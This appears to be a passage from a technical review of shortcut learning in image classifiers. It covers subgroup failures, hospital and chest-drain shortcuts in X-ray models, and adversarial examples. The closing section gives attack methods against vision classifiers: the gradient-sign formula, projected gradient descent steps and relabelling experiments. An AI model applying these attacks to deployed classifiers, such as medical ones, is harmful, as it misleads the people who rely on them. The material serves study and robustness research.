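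Two images are far too few to choose between models. A model's measured accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If one model's true accuracy on the group is 80% and another's is 50%, the worse model will score higher 11% of the time, and the two will tie 33% of the time. Delzer and Bender found that some methods did better with inaccurate group labels than with correct ones, and they attribute this to unreliable model selection.

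The inaccurate labels came from a program called SpRAy. It makes a heat map of the pixels that influenced each of the model's answers and groups similar maps, in the hope that each cluster reflects a different decision rule. SpRAy worked almost perfectly on artificial pictures in which the cue was a bright or dark background, but it failed on photographs of celebrities where the cue for blond hair was the person's gender, and tended to sort them by background colour instead. Even when it worked, people who already knew what they were looking for had to do a lot of manual searching. Delzer and Bender know of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling by hand, which is rarely practical for a large dataset.

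Under these conditions, the older remedies helped much less than they did on Waterbirds. On the artificial pictures, last-layer retraining raised the average of the four group accuracies only from 51.1% to 52.1%, and group DRO raised it to 61.3%. The test was harsh on last-layer retraining because the researchers had no spare images and reused training images that the network already classified correctly. On a medical dataset with at least 93 training images in every group, last-layer retraining raised the average from 72.5% to 82.7%.

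Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the best results overall, reaching 94.5% on the artificial pictures. It edits each image just enough to change the model's answer, and a teacher then checks whether the correct answer has changed too. If not, the method adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. The method needs no group labels, but its results here deserve some caution because Bender is one of its inventors, and the teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which no other method had access to. In practice, a human expert would have to judge the edited images.

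Labels for some groups may not be enough either. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that there is always at least one group whose omission from group DRO's list means either that ordinary training would have served the remaining groups just as well, or that group DRO can do worse than ordinary training on the omitted group. This doesn't mean that every omission does harm. Sagawa and colleagues had found that a rough description of the groups can work. On the celebrity photographs, they replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training.

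### Under-represented people

Blond men are the rare group in those celebrity photographs, making up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. A model trained in the ordinary way classified hair colour with an average accuracy of 94.8%, but its accuracy on blond men was only 41.1%. They are at a disadvantage because there are few of them and because they break the link between blond hair and women. Group DRO raised accuracy on blond men to 88.9%.

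A model can also do badly on a group because its training data included too few people from that group, with no misleading cue involved. The best-known evidence is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They sorted 1,270 faces by gender and skin tone and tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. No product misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Looking at gender or skin tone alone would have understated the gap. The companies had not published their training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru couldn't establish how much of the gap came from a shortage of darker faces.

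Publishing the results seems to have prompted the three companies to improve their systems. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a 2019 paper, all three had greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. Amazon's and Kairos's systems, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

Some dataset builders now plan for such differences from the start. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives the example of PIQ23, a set of portraits that controls for skin tone, age, gender, lighting and distance from the camera. But *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* shows that even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, a model can do worse on one group if that group's examples are harder for it to learn.

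### Backgrounds and cameras in pretrained models

Backgrounds can also reduce a model's accuracy when researchers haven't manipulated its training data. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, using nine broad categories of object. A classifier built on these features could recognise objects without their usual scenery, with 92% accuracy on a plain black background, but its accuracy fell to 86% when the objects were placed on random backgrounds from other photographs.

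Larger and newer models also pick up cues that people can't see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Ramos and others had already shown that these numbers reveal how a picture was made, including the type of camera and the JPEG compression settings. This holds for widely used encoders such as CLIP, which learned from images and their captions.

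An encoder might register the type of camera without this affecting what it recognises. To check, the researchers give it a photograph and have it find another picture of the same thing, taken with a different type of camera. They compare its success when the wrong candidates come from the same type of camera as the original photograph with its success when they come from a different type. For many encoders the results differ, which would not happen if they responded only to the content.

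Stojnić and colleagues trace this to the same cause as in Waterbirds. In a large collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time. To test whether links between category and image processing affect training, the researchers recompressed ImageNet with 22 JPEG settings and assigned each category one setting for a chosen share of its images. As that share rose, the trained networks did worse on the original test images. They did better on test images with the same artificial link, so a standard held-out test would have shown an improvement.

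Randomly altering colours, blurring pictures and turning some of them grey during training made a network far less sensitive to both cameras and compression. DINOv2, an encoder trained with all three changes, is among the least sensitive of the large models. Adding one layer to an already trained encoder removes much of the camera and compression information, reportedly with no loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks. Some users may prefer to keep that information, since it partly explains why certain encoders detect AI-generated images well.

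## Chest X-rays: recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Researchers deliberately linked backgrounds to bird types in Waterbirds, but hospitals create similar misleading links by accident. Staff often X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, and those images look different from ones taken in the radiology department, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. A model that recognises the machine or the hospital can therefore predict the diagnosis fairly well without using the lungs' appearance.

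Most researchers train these models on a few large public collections, which also contain many wrong labels. Software assigned most of the labels in these collections.

### Labels taken from written reports

Radiologists describe each X-ray in a short written report. Training a classifier requires a yes-or-no label for each disease, and reading hundreds of thousands of reports by hand would take too long, so dataset builders use software to extract the labels from the text. ChestX-ray14 (from the US National Institutes of Health, NIH), CheXpert (from Stanford) and MIMIC-CXR (from a Boston hospital) all got their labels this way. For PadChest, a Spanish collection, people labelled 27% of the reports by hand and a neural network labelled the rest.

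The software often has trouble with negation. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) shows a report that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", which the software labelled as pneumonia. Phrases such as "cannot exclude effusion" are also difficult, because the radiologist has not said yes or no. CheXpert labels such cases "uncertain", while ChestX-ray14 often labels them yes or no. Most of the software also labels a whole report rather than each image, so an image can be labelled with a finding that appears only in another image from the same visit.

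Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists check the labels on 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 images for each of six labels. The radiologists agreed with between 49% and 59% of the labels, depending on the radiologist and the dataset. For CheXpert's pneumonia labels, one radiologist agreed with only 35% and the other with only 15%.

Some of this is ordinary disagreement between readers, since the two radiologists also differed from each other on about a fifth of the images. But at least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 of the CheXpert images, and in 64 of those the original report fitted the radiologist's answer better than the label. Most of the errors therefore arose when software turned the report into a label. The error rate for a whole collection is probably lower than in this sample, because "no finding" labels are more common in the collections and the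 radiologists accepted 75% to 85% of them.

These errors are unlikely to be random. A report usually rules out pneumonia because a doctor suspected it, so most false pneumonia labels probably belong to patients with coughs and fevers.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems and tested them on a third. They had 158,323 images in total:

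| Hospital system | Images | With pneumonia | Share | Who or what read the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% | Software with handwritten rules |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% | Software trained on 405 hand-labelled reports |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% | People |

Mount Sinai's share is so high partly because most of its images were portable scans of inpatients, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. The label also meant something different at Mount Sinai, where the software counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

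The researchers kept 20% of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients for testing and used all the Indiana images as an external test. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
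| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The jointly trained model's AUC fell from 0.931 on held-out images to 0.815 in Indiana, where it still did better than either of the other two models. The 0.931 needs explaining more than the drop does, because within a single hospital system the model's AUC was only 0.733 or 0.805, depending on the system. That was about the same as for the model trained on that system alone.

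### Ranking patients by hospital alone

The explanation lies in how AUC treats a mixed set of images. Suppose a rule ignores the picture and gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. From the counts above, 91.5% of the images with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai, and 79.9% of those without it come from NIH. If we draw one image of each kind at random, there are three possible results:

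- The pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. The probability is 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731.
- Both are from the same system, so they tie. The probability is 0.915 × 0.201 + 0.085 × 0.799 = 0.252.
- The pneumonia image is from NIH and the other is from Mount Sinai, so the rule ranks them wrongly. The probability is 0.085 × 0.201 = 0.017.

A tie counts as half, so

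$$\text{AUC} = 0.731 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.252) \approx 0.857$$

Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for their test images, where the proportions differ slightly. A rule that uses no information about the lungs therefore scores higher than any of their models did within one hospital system.

About a quarter of the pairs are from the same system, and the joint model ranked 73% to 81% of those correctly. To reach 0.931 overall, it must have ranked about 98% of the pairs from different systems correctly, which the hospital-only rule also does.

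This doesn't help a doctor who works in one hospital. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the joint model correctly cleared 71% of the pneumonia-free images in the combined test. With a separate threshold for each hospital system, it cleared only 45% at Mount Sinai and 23% at NIH.

### Changing only the prevalence

A network can only use the hospital as a clue if it can tell which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. In a sample of NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were individually enough to identify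 the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Training on data from a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable scans came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed, which they noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

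These results show that a pneumonia model could use the hospital as a shortcut. To find out whether it does, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients overall in every dataset, but its distribution between the two systems varied. The last column is the AUC for ranking by hospital alone, calculated from the shares in the first two columns:

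| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both systems | AUC, Indiana | Hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |

This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which could also have occurred because Indiana's patients were less ill or because people rather than software had assigned its labels. The new experiment changed only the link between hospital and pneumonia, keeping the hospitals, labelling methods and dataset sizes the same. The model's score on its own hospitals rose as that link grew stronger, and the gap between the internal and external tests almost disappeared when there was no link.

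The Indiana column is much less certain, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals for the first row (0.552 to 0.730) and the third (0.645 to 0.819) overlap. The experiment clearly shows that the internal gains did not carry over to a new hospital, but it is weaker evidence that the shortcut made the model worse there.

### Chest drains

Some shortcuts work in almost every hospital, so an external test won't expose them. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is much easier to see on an X-ray than the collapsed lung. Many images labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show patients who had already been diagnosed and treated.

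Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no chest drain. The researchers then split the pneumothorax images in the test set by whether they showed a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without, compared with 0.87 overall.

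About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflects patients who had already been diagnosed. A pneumothorax can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. The model would therefore be least reliable for the patients who most need a diagnosis, such as new arrivals in an emergency department, who don't yet have drains.

The gap alone doesn't prove that the network used the drains, since the untreated cases might also have been smaller and harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence. It reports that models predicted pneumothorax with more confidence whenever a drain was present, even in patients without a pneumothorax. This held for both sexes and in two datasets.

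Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for cases like this, in which one label covers several subgroups and good average performance hides failure on one of them. This can also happen without a shortcut. A hip-fracture detector caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, which are rare and hard to see.

Having a radiologist label every possible subgroup is slow, so the researchers also tried to find subgroups automatically. They grouped together pneumothorax images for which the network had computed similar features. In the cluster with the most errors, 17% of the images showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with the fewest. The same method failed to separate the known subgroups in a set of bone X-rays, so it can't replace checking by hand.

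### COVID-19 detectors

Many groups that built COVID-19 detectors in 2020 took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a dataset of this kind, with 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 older images from the NIH. Anything that distinguished the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

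Networks trained on this dataset did very well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. They were testing whether the gap arose simply because scientific papers tend to print unusually clear cases.

They then edited the images. Swapping the left and right markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative one changed the networks' outputs significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, probably because patients were positioned differently in the two sources.

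In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) tried to remove such clues by cropping each image to the lungs. They trained a network to tell German COVID-19 patients from NIH patients with other kinds of pneumonia. Its AUC was 1.00 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. An AUC below 0.5 means that, in most pairs of one patient with COVID-19 and one without, the network gave the higher COVID-19 score to the wrong patient. This suggests it had learned features of the original sources that were misleading elsewhere.

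Taking both kinds of image from the same Spanish region helped only partly. The AUC still fell from 0.96 on held-out images to 0.63 on images from new sources. DeGrave and colleagues also found a large drop with data from that region.

The same mistake can occur with any kind of medical image. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* (2026) describes a collection of eye photographs in which every image of diabetic retinopathy came from one source and every image of six other classes came from elsewhere. A rule that used only the width of the image file assigned 11,221 of 11,223 images to the correct group.

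### Four public datasets compared

Rafferty and Rajan tested the problem more broadly by training seven types of network on each of the four large public collections and testing every model on all four. These are the AUCs for one of the seven, DenseNet-161, averaged over six labels:

| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
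| CheXpert | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

DenseNet-161 always did best on the collection it had trained on, and in several cases it did no better than guessing on another. The other networks mostly followed the same pattern, though a few scored higher on PadChest than on the collection they had trained on. No type of network consistently did well on new collections. Many models flagged nearly every image from a new collection when their decision thresholds had been chosen on the original one.

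The size of these drops calls for some caution. They are much larger than the ones Zech and colleagues found, and the results vary widely between networks. For models trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest, the AUC ranged from 0.485 to 0.860. The researchers trained each network only once per collection, so chance may account for some of this variation. Differences in how each collection's images were processed may matter as much as differences between the hospitals.

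They also repeated the Name That Dataset game with X-rays. A network identified which of the four collections an image came from almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.993. All the images were taken from the same angle, so the network wasn't recognising different views. As with the hospitals in the 2018 study, this shows that the images contain a clue to their source, but it doesn't show that a disease classifier uses it.

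### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Newer medical models learn from images paired with written text, and many can answer questions about a picture. These vision-language models don't need a yes-or-no label for every disease, but their training images and reports come from the same hospitals, so they can learn the same shortcuts.

*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) examines the lists of numbers that large pretrained models produce to describe an X-ray. Using only these numbers, a simple classifier was 85.7% accurate at identifying the scanner's manufacturer from 15 options and 46.6% accurate at identifying the institution from 37. How closely two models agreed about an image also depended much more on the dataset it came from than on the diseases it showed.

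In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for the chest-drain shortcut in MedCLIP, a vision-language model. They trained simple classifiers on the output of its successive layers without changing the model itself. The final classifier's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without.

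This gap is far smaller than the one from 2019, but the two are hard to compare. Pedersen and colleagues also had drain labels for patients without a pneumothorax, so they could calculate an AUC using only patients with drains. A drain can't help a model tell those patients apart, so a small gap is compatible with heavy reliance on drains. Among patients without a pneumothorax, the classifiers' answers were more confident when a drain was present, a sign of the shortcut. However, software had assigned those drain labels, and when the researchers inspected five of the images, they found drains in three that were labelled "no drain".

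Editing an image gives a clearer answer, because only one thing changes. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a single disease to normal X-rays. All four existing models they tested also raised their predictions for other diseases. The effect was strongest in ElixrB, a large pretrained model, whose predictions for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. The models seem to have learned, in part, that one visible illness makes others more likely. Some of the increase may be justified, though, because the generator often also enlarged the heart, whatever disease the researchers had asked for.

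Models that generate text can also rely on clues other than the disease. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Lateef and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a model's answers depend on thousands of visual concepts. In a supplementary test, a model that sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal relied on "wiring", such as pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. Test questions can encourage this by including clues that give away the answer. *MedQA-MM* (2026) lists such clues in medical image questions, including drains, portable-scan markers and arrows that point to the problem.

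### What external tests can show

External testing has been the most useful check so far, and it still catches serious failures. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) describes a tuberculosis classifier that was nearly perfect on held-out images from its training source but much worse on two other collections.

But a model can pass an external test by using a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray in images from new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either is linked to the disease in both places, the external score will be too high. DeGrave and colleagues therefore recommend checking which parts of the image a model uses, as well as testing it elsewhere.

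External test sets can also be too small or too unusual to give a clear answer. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition on rare findings, one external test had only 79 images, and the organisers warn against attributing the difference in scores to the hospital alone. With large pretrained models, the "external" images may also have been in the training data. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* found that this was true of one model it examined and could not rule it out for others.

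When a model performs worse on an external test, training it on some local images often reduces the gap. Ben Ahmed and colleagues improved their COVID-19 detector on two new sources by training it further on 80 images from each. They couldn't establish whether the detector had learned signs of the disease or just new clues about the sources. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports that local training also closed much of the gap for patients in Thailand.

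### Balancing the data and correcting the labels

Balanced sampling removes a shortcut if the designers know what it is. In the prevalence experiment, giving both hospital systems the same share of pneumonia almost eliminated the gap between the internal and external tests. It did so by lowering the internal score, which the shortcut had inflated, and the balanced model was still not very accurate. Balancing the hospitals also doesn't stop a model from using drains or other clues within each hospital.

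In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) propose correcting the model's scores instead of its training data. They trained a network on CheXpert images in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other patients didn't. Its AUC was 0.995 on test images that followed this pattern but 0.23 on images that broke it. An AUC of 0.23 means the network usually gave a higher score to a healthy lung with a drain than to a collapsed lung without one.

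They attribute this to the network learning a different starting probability for each group. Suppose 75% of the training patients with drains have a pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without. One can remove this difference by dividing the predicted odds by three for patients with drains and multiplying them by three for the others. A patient with a drain and a score of 0.60 then drops to 0.33, while a patient without one and a score of 0.40 rises to 0.67, so the second patient now ranks higher.

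Fitting a correction of this kind separately to each group brought the AUC to 0.73 on both sets of test images. This agrees with the Waterbirds result that a network can learn the right features and still give them too little weight. However, the test sets had only 100 images, and using the method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Kina and Petersen also found the shortcut in classifiers built on large pretrained models, so better pretraining had not removed it.

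Experts have mostly relabelled test images, because relabelling whole training collections would cost too much. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses 720 images from CheXpert, labelled by the consensus of three or five radiologists, and 3,000 from VinDr-CXR, labelled by the consensus of five. Labels like these help researchers distinguish a model's errors from those of the labelling software. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers found that models with good average accuracy failed on particular diseases. They repeated the main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax, so mislabelled images were an unlikely explanation. Better labels can't remove a shortcut, though, because a drain predicts a pneumothorax just as well when every label is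 right.

### Evidence from clinical use

Most of these studies tested models on stored images, which can't show whether doctors would make better decisions with a model's help. In 2018, Zech and colleagues called for tests on new patients at a variety of hospitals that would also measure how the model affected diagnoses. The Thai researchers came closer to this by testing their system across a network of hospitals, but accurate detection doesn't establish that patients benefit.

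Cooke and colleagues report that hospitals have been slow to adopt such tools, partly because the models do badly on unfamiliar data and reach their answers in ways that are hard to explain. They also cite evidence that working with a model can make radiologists less accurate.

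## Adversarial examples: small changes that flip a classifier's answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. An altered photograph usually looks the same as the original. Image classifiers rely on some cues that people can see once they know to look, such as a chest drain on an X-ray, but they also rely on patterns too faint for people to see. An attacker can use these faint patterns to change a classifier's answer, even if the classifier learned from correct labels and does very well on ordinary photographs.

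### A search for the smallest change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a trained network f give an image x a label l of their choice:

$$\min_{r} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

Here n is the number of brightness values in the image, and the second condition keeps each one between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is too hard for a large network, so the researchers minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the label l. The attack works like training, except that it adjusts the image instead of the parameters.

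The search worked for every image and every network they tried. In one demonstration, they took photographs that AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, had classified correctly and altered them until it labelled them all "ostrich". The average change was about 0.65% of the brightness range.

Random changes do much less damage than changes designed for a particular network. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51% right. Designed changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced the target network's accuracy to zero.

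The changes also worked on networks they weren't designed for. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digits in half and trained networks on each half. Changes designed for a network trained on one half, when enlarged somewhat, made networks trained on the other half wrong 22% to 50% of the time, compared with less than 3% for random noise of the same strength. The weakness therefore can't come only from memorising a particular set of examples.

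### Many small changes add up

Early explanations blamed overfitting or the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that even a linear model has the problem if its input is large enough. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the brightness values, and an attacker may change each value by at most ε. The attacker does best by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. If m is the average absolute weight, the score rises by

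$$\varepsilon \, m \, n$$

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 values. Suppose the average absolute weight is 0.01 and an attacker changes each value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, in the direction that raises the score. The score then rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9, which in logistic regression is enough to raise a probability from 5% to 95%. If the attacker chose the directions at random and all the weights were the same size, the score would typically move by only about 0.015, because the increases and decreases would nearly cancel.

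A neural network isn't linear, but over a small range it often behaves almost as if it were. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replace the weights with the slope of the loss for each brightness value:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

J is the training loss, θ the network's parameters and y the correct label. This gradient-sign method needs one calculation per image, whereas the earlier search needed many. With ε = 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. A quarter of the brightness range is a large change, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. A change of 0.007 to an ImageNet photograph altered the answer of GoogLeNet, a much larger network.

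Logistic regression has no hidden layers, yet its error rate at telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% under the same attack, so depth is not the cause. But the linear explanation does not account for why training gives so much weight to patterns that people can't see.

### The attacker's limit and robust accuracy

An attacker with no limit could simply replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so researchers set a maximum change. The most common rule is that no brightness value may move by more than ε. Researchers usually set ε to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, for CIFAR-10, and to 4/255 for ImageNet. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit:

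$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Pr\big[f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\big]$$

The symbol ‖δ‖∞ means the largest change to any single value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so nobody can try every allowed combination of changes. Testers instead run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Without a mathematical proof, this count is only an upper bound, because a better attack might lower it.

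The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats a small gradient-sign step many times, and after each step it resets any value that has passed the allowed limit to that limit. For example, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of 2/255 during training and 40 steps in some of its tests.

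### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks respond to faint patterns because those patterns really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

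$$E[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if this remains true after the attacker has made the most damaging allowed change to each image:

$$E\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose one feature averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1 towards the wrong class. The averages become +0.9 and −0.9, so the feature still indicates the right class and is robust. A second feature averages +0.3 for dogs and −0.3 for cats, and the attacker can shift it by 0.5. Its averages become −0.2 and +0.2, so under attack it indicates the wrong class. The second feature is useful but not robust, and ordinary training uses both kinds.

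To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images with labels that look wrong to people:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule. One such rule moves every image to the next class on the list, so cats become "deer" and dogs become "frog".
3. Alter the image slightly until the classifier gives it the target label.
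4. Record the target as the image's label. A person now sees an ordinary dog labelled "frog".
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
6. Test it on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

They repeated the experiment with Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
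|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% right on CIFAR-10. The result for fixed targets is more striking because a network that had learned from visible shapes would have learned to label dogs as frogs, and would get ordinary dogs wrong. To get 43.7% right, the new network must have learned from the faint changes added in step 3, and the same faint patterns must occur in ordinary pictures of frogs.

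As in the star-and-moon experiment, the labels don't specify which predictive patterns people would accept. When backgrounds are misleading, as in Waterbirds, a designer can see the unwanted pattern and collect pictures that don't follow it, but nobody can do this by eye for a pattern that people can't see.

The idea could also explain why attacks carry over between networks. If the faint patterns are in the data, separately trained networks are likely to learn many of the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the fixed-target images. Attacks designed for the original classifier worked most often on the types that learned most from these images.

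### Published objections and the reply

The online journal *Distill* published several responses. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the random-target experiment doesn't completely exclude robust features. When the targets are random, visible features start out unrelated to the new labels, but the attack moves them slightly towards the target, so a network can learn from them. Goh found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy.

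Ilyas's team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had designed the fixed-target experiment to deal with this problem. In that experiment, the visible features point firmly to the original class, and a small change can't reverse them. This answers Goh's objection well, but it means relying on the lower figures in the table.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features at all. Nakkiran's attack looks for a change that makes one network give the target label while ten similar networks still give the correct one. In symbols, it minimises

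$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

where t is the target class and y the correct one. The attack worked on the chosen network 98.6% of the time, but carried over to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with these images, the new network got only 2.5% of ordinary images right. With ordinary attacks, it got 23.7% right.

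Networks can clearly learn the faint patterns, but whether they prefer them to visible shapes seems to depend on the attack. In Nakkiran's experiments, the network that got 23.7% of ordinary images right gave the shifted answer, such as "frog" for a dog, on 40.4% of them, so it relied more on visible shapes. When the attack instead limited the total size of the change, correct answers were slightly ahead, at 33.2% to 27.3%. Engstrom and colleagues say that the faint patterns had more influence in their own experiments.

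Nakkiran also built a dataset in which wrong labels made a network brittle. The pictures were all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. It then changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it memorised the errors. The data contain no faint predictive pattern, so here the weakness came from fitting noise.

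Eric Wallace suggested that the new network in the relabelling experiment was simply copying the old one, a process known as distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that their own view was similar. If the old network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label green pictures "frog", and a network trained on those labels will learn the same link. But copying can help the new network classify ordinary images only if what it copies is useful for those images.

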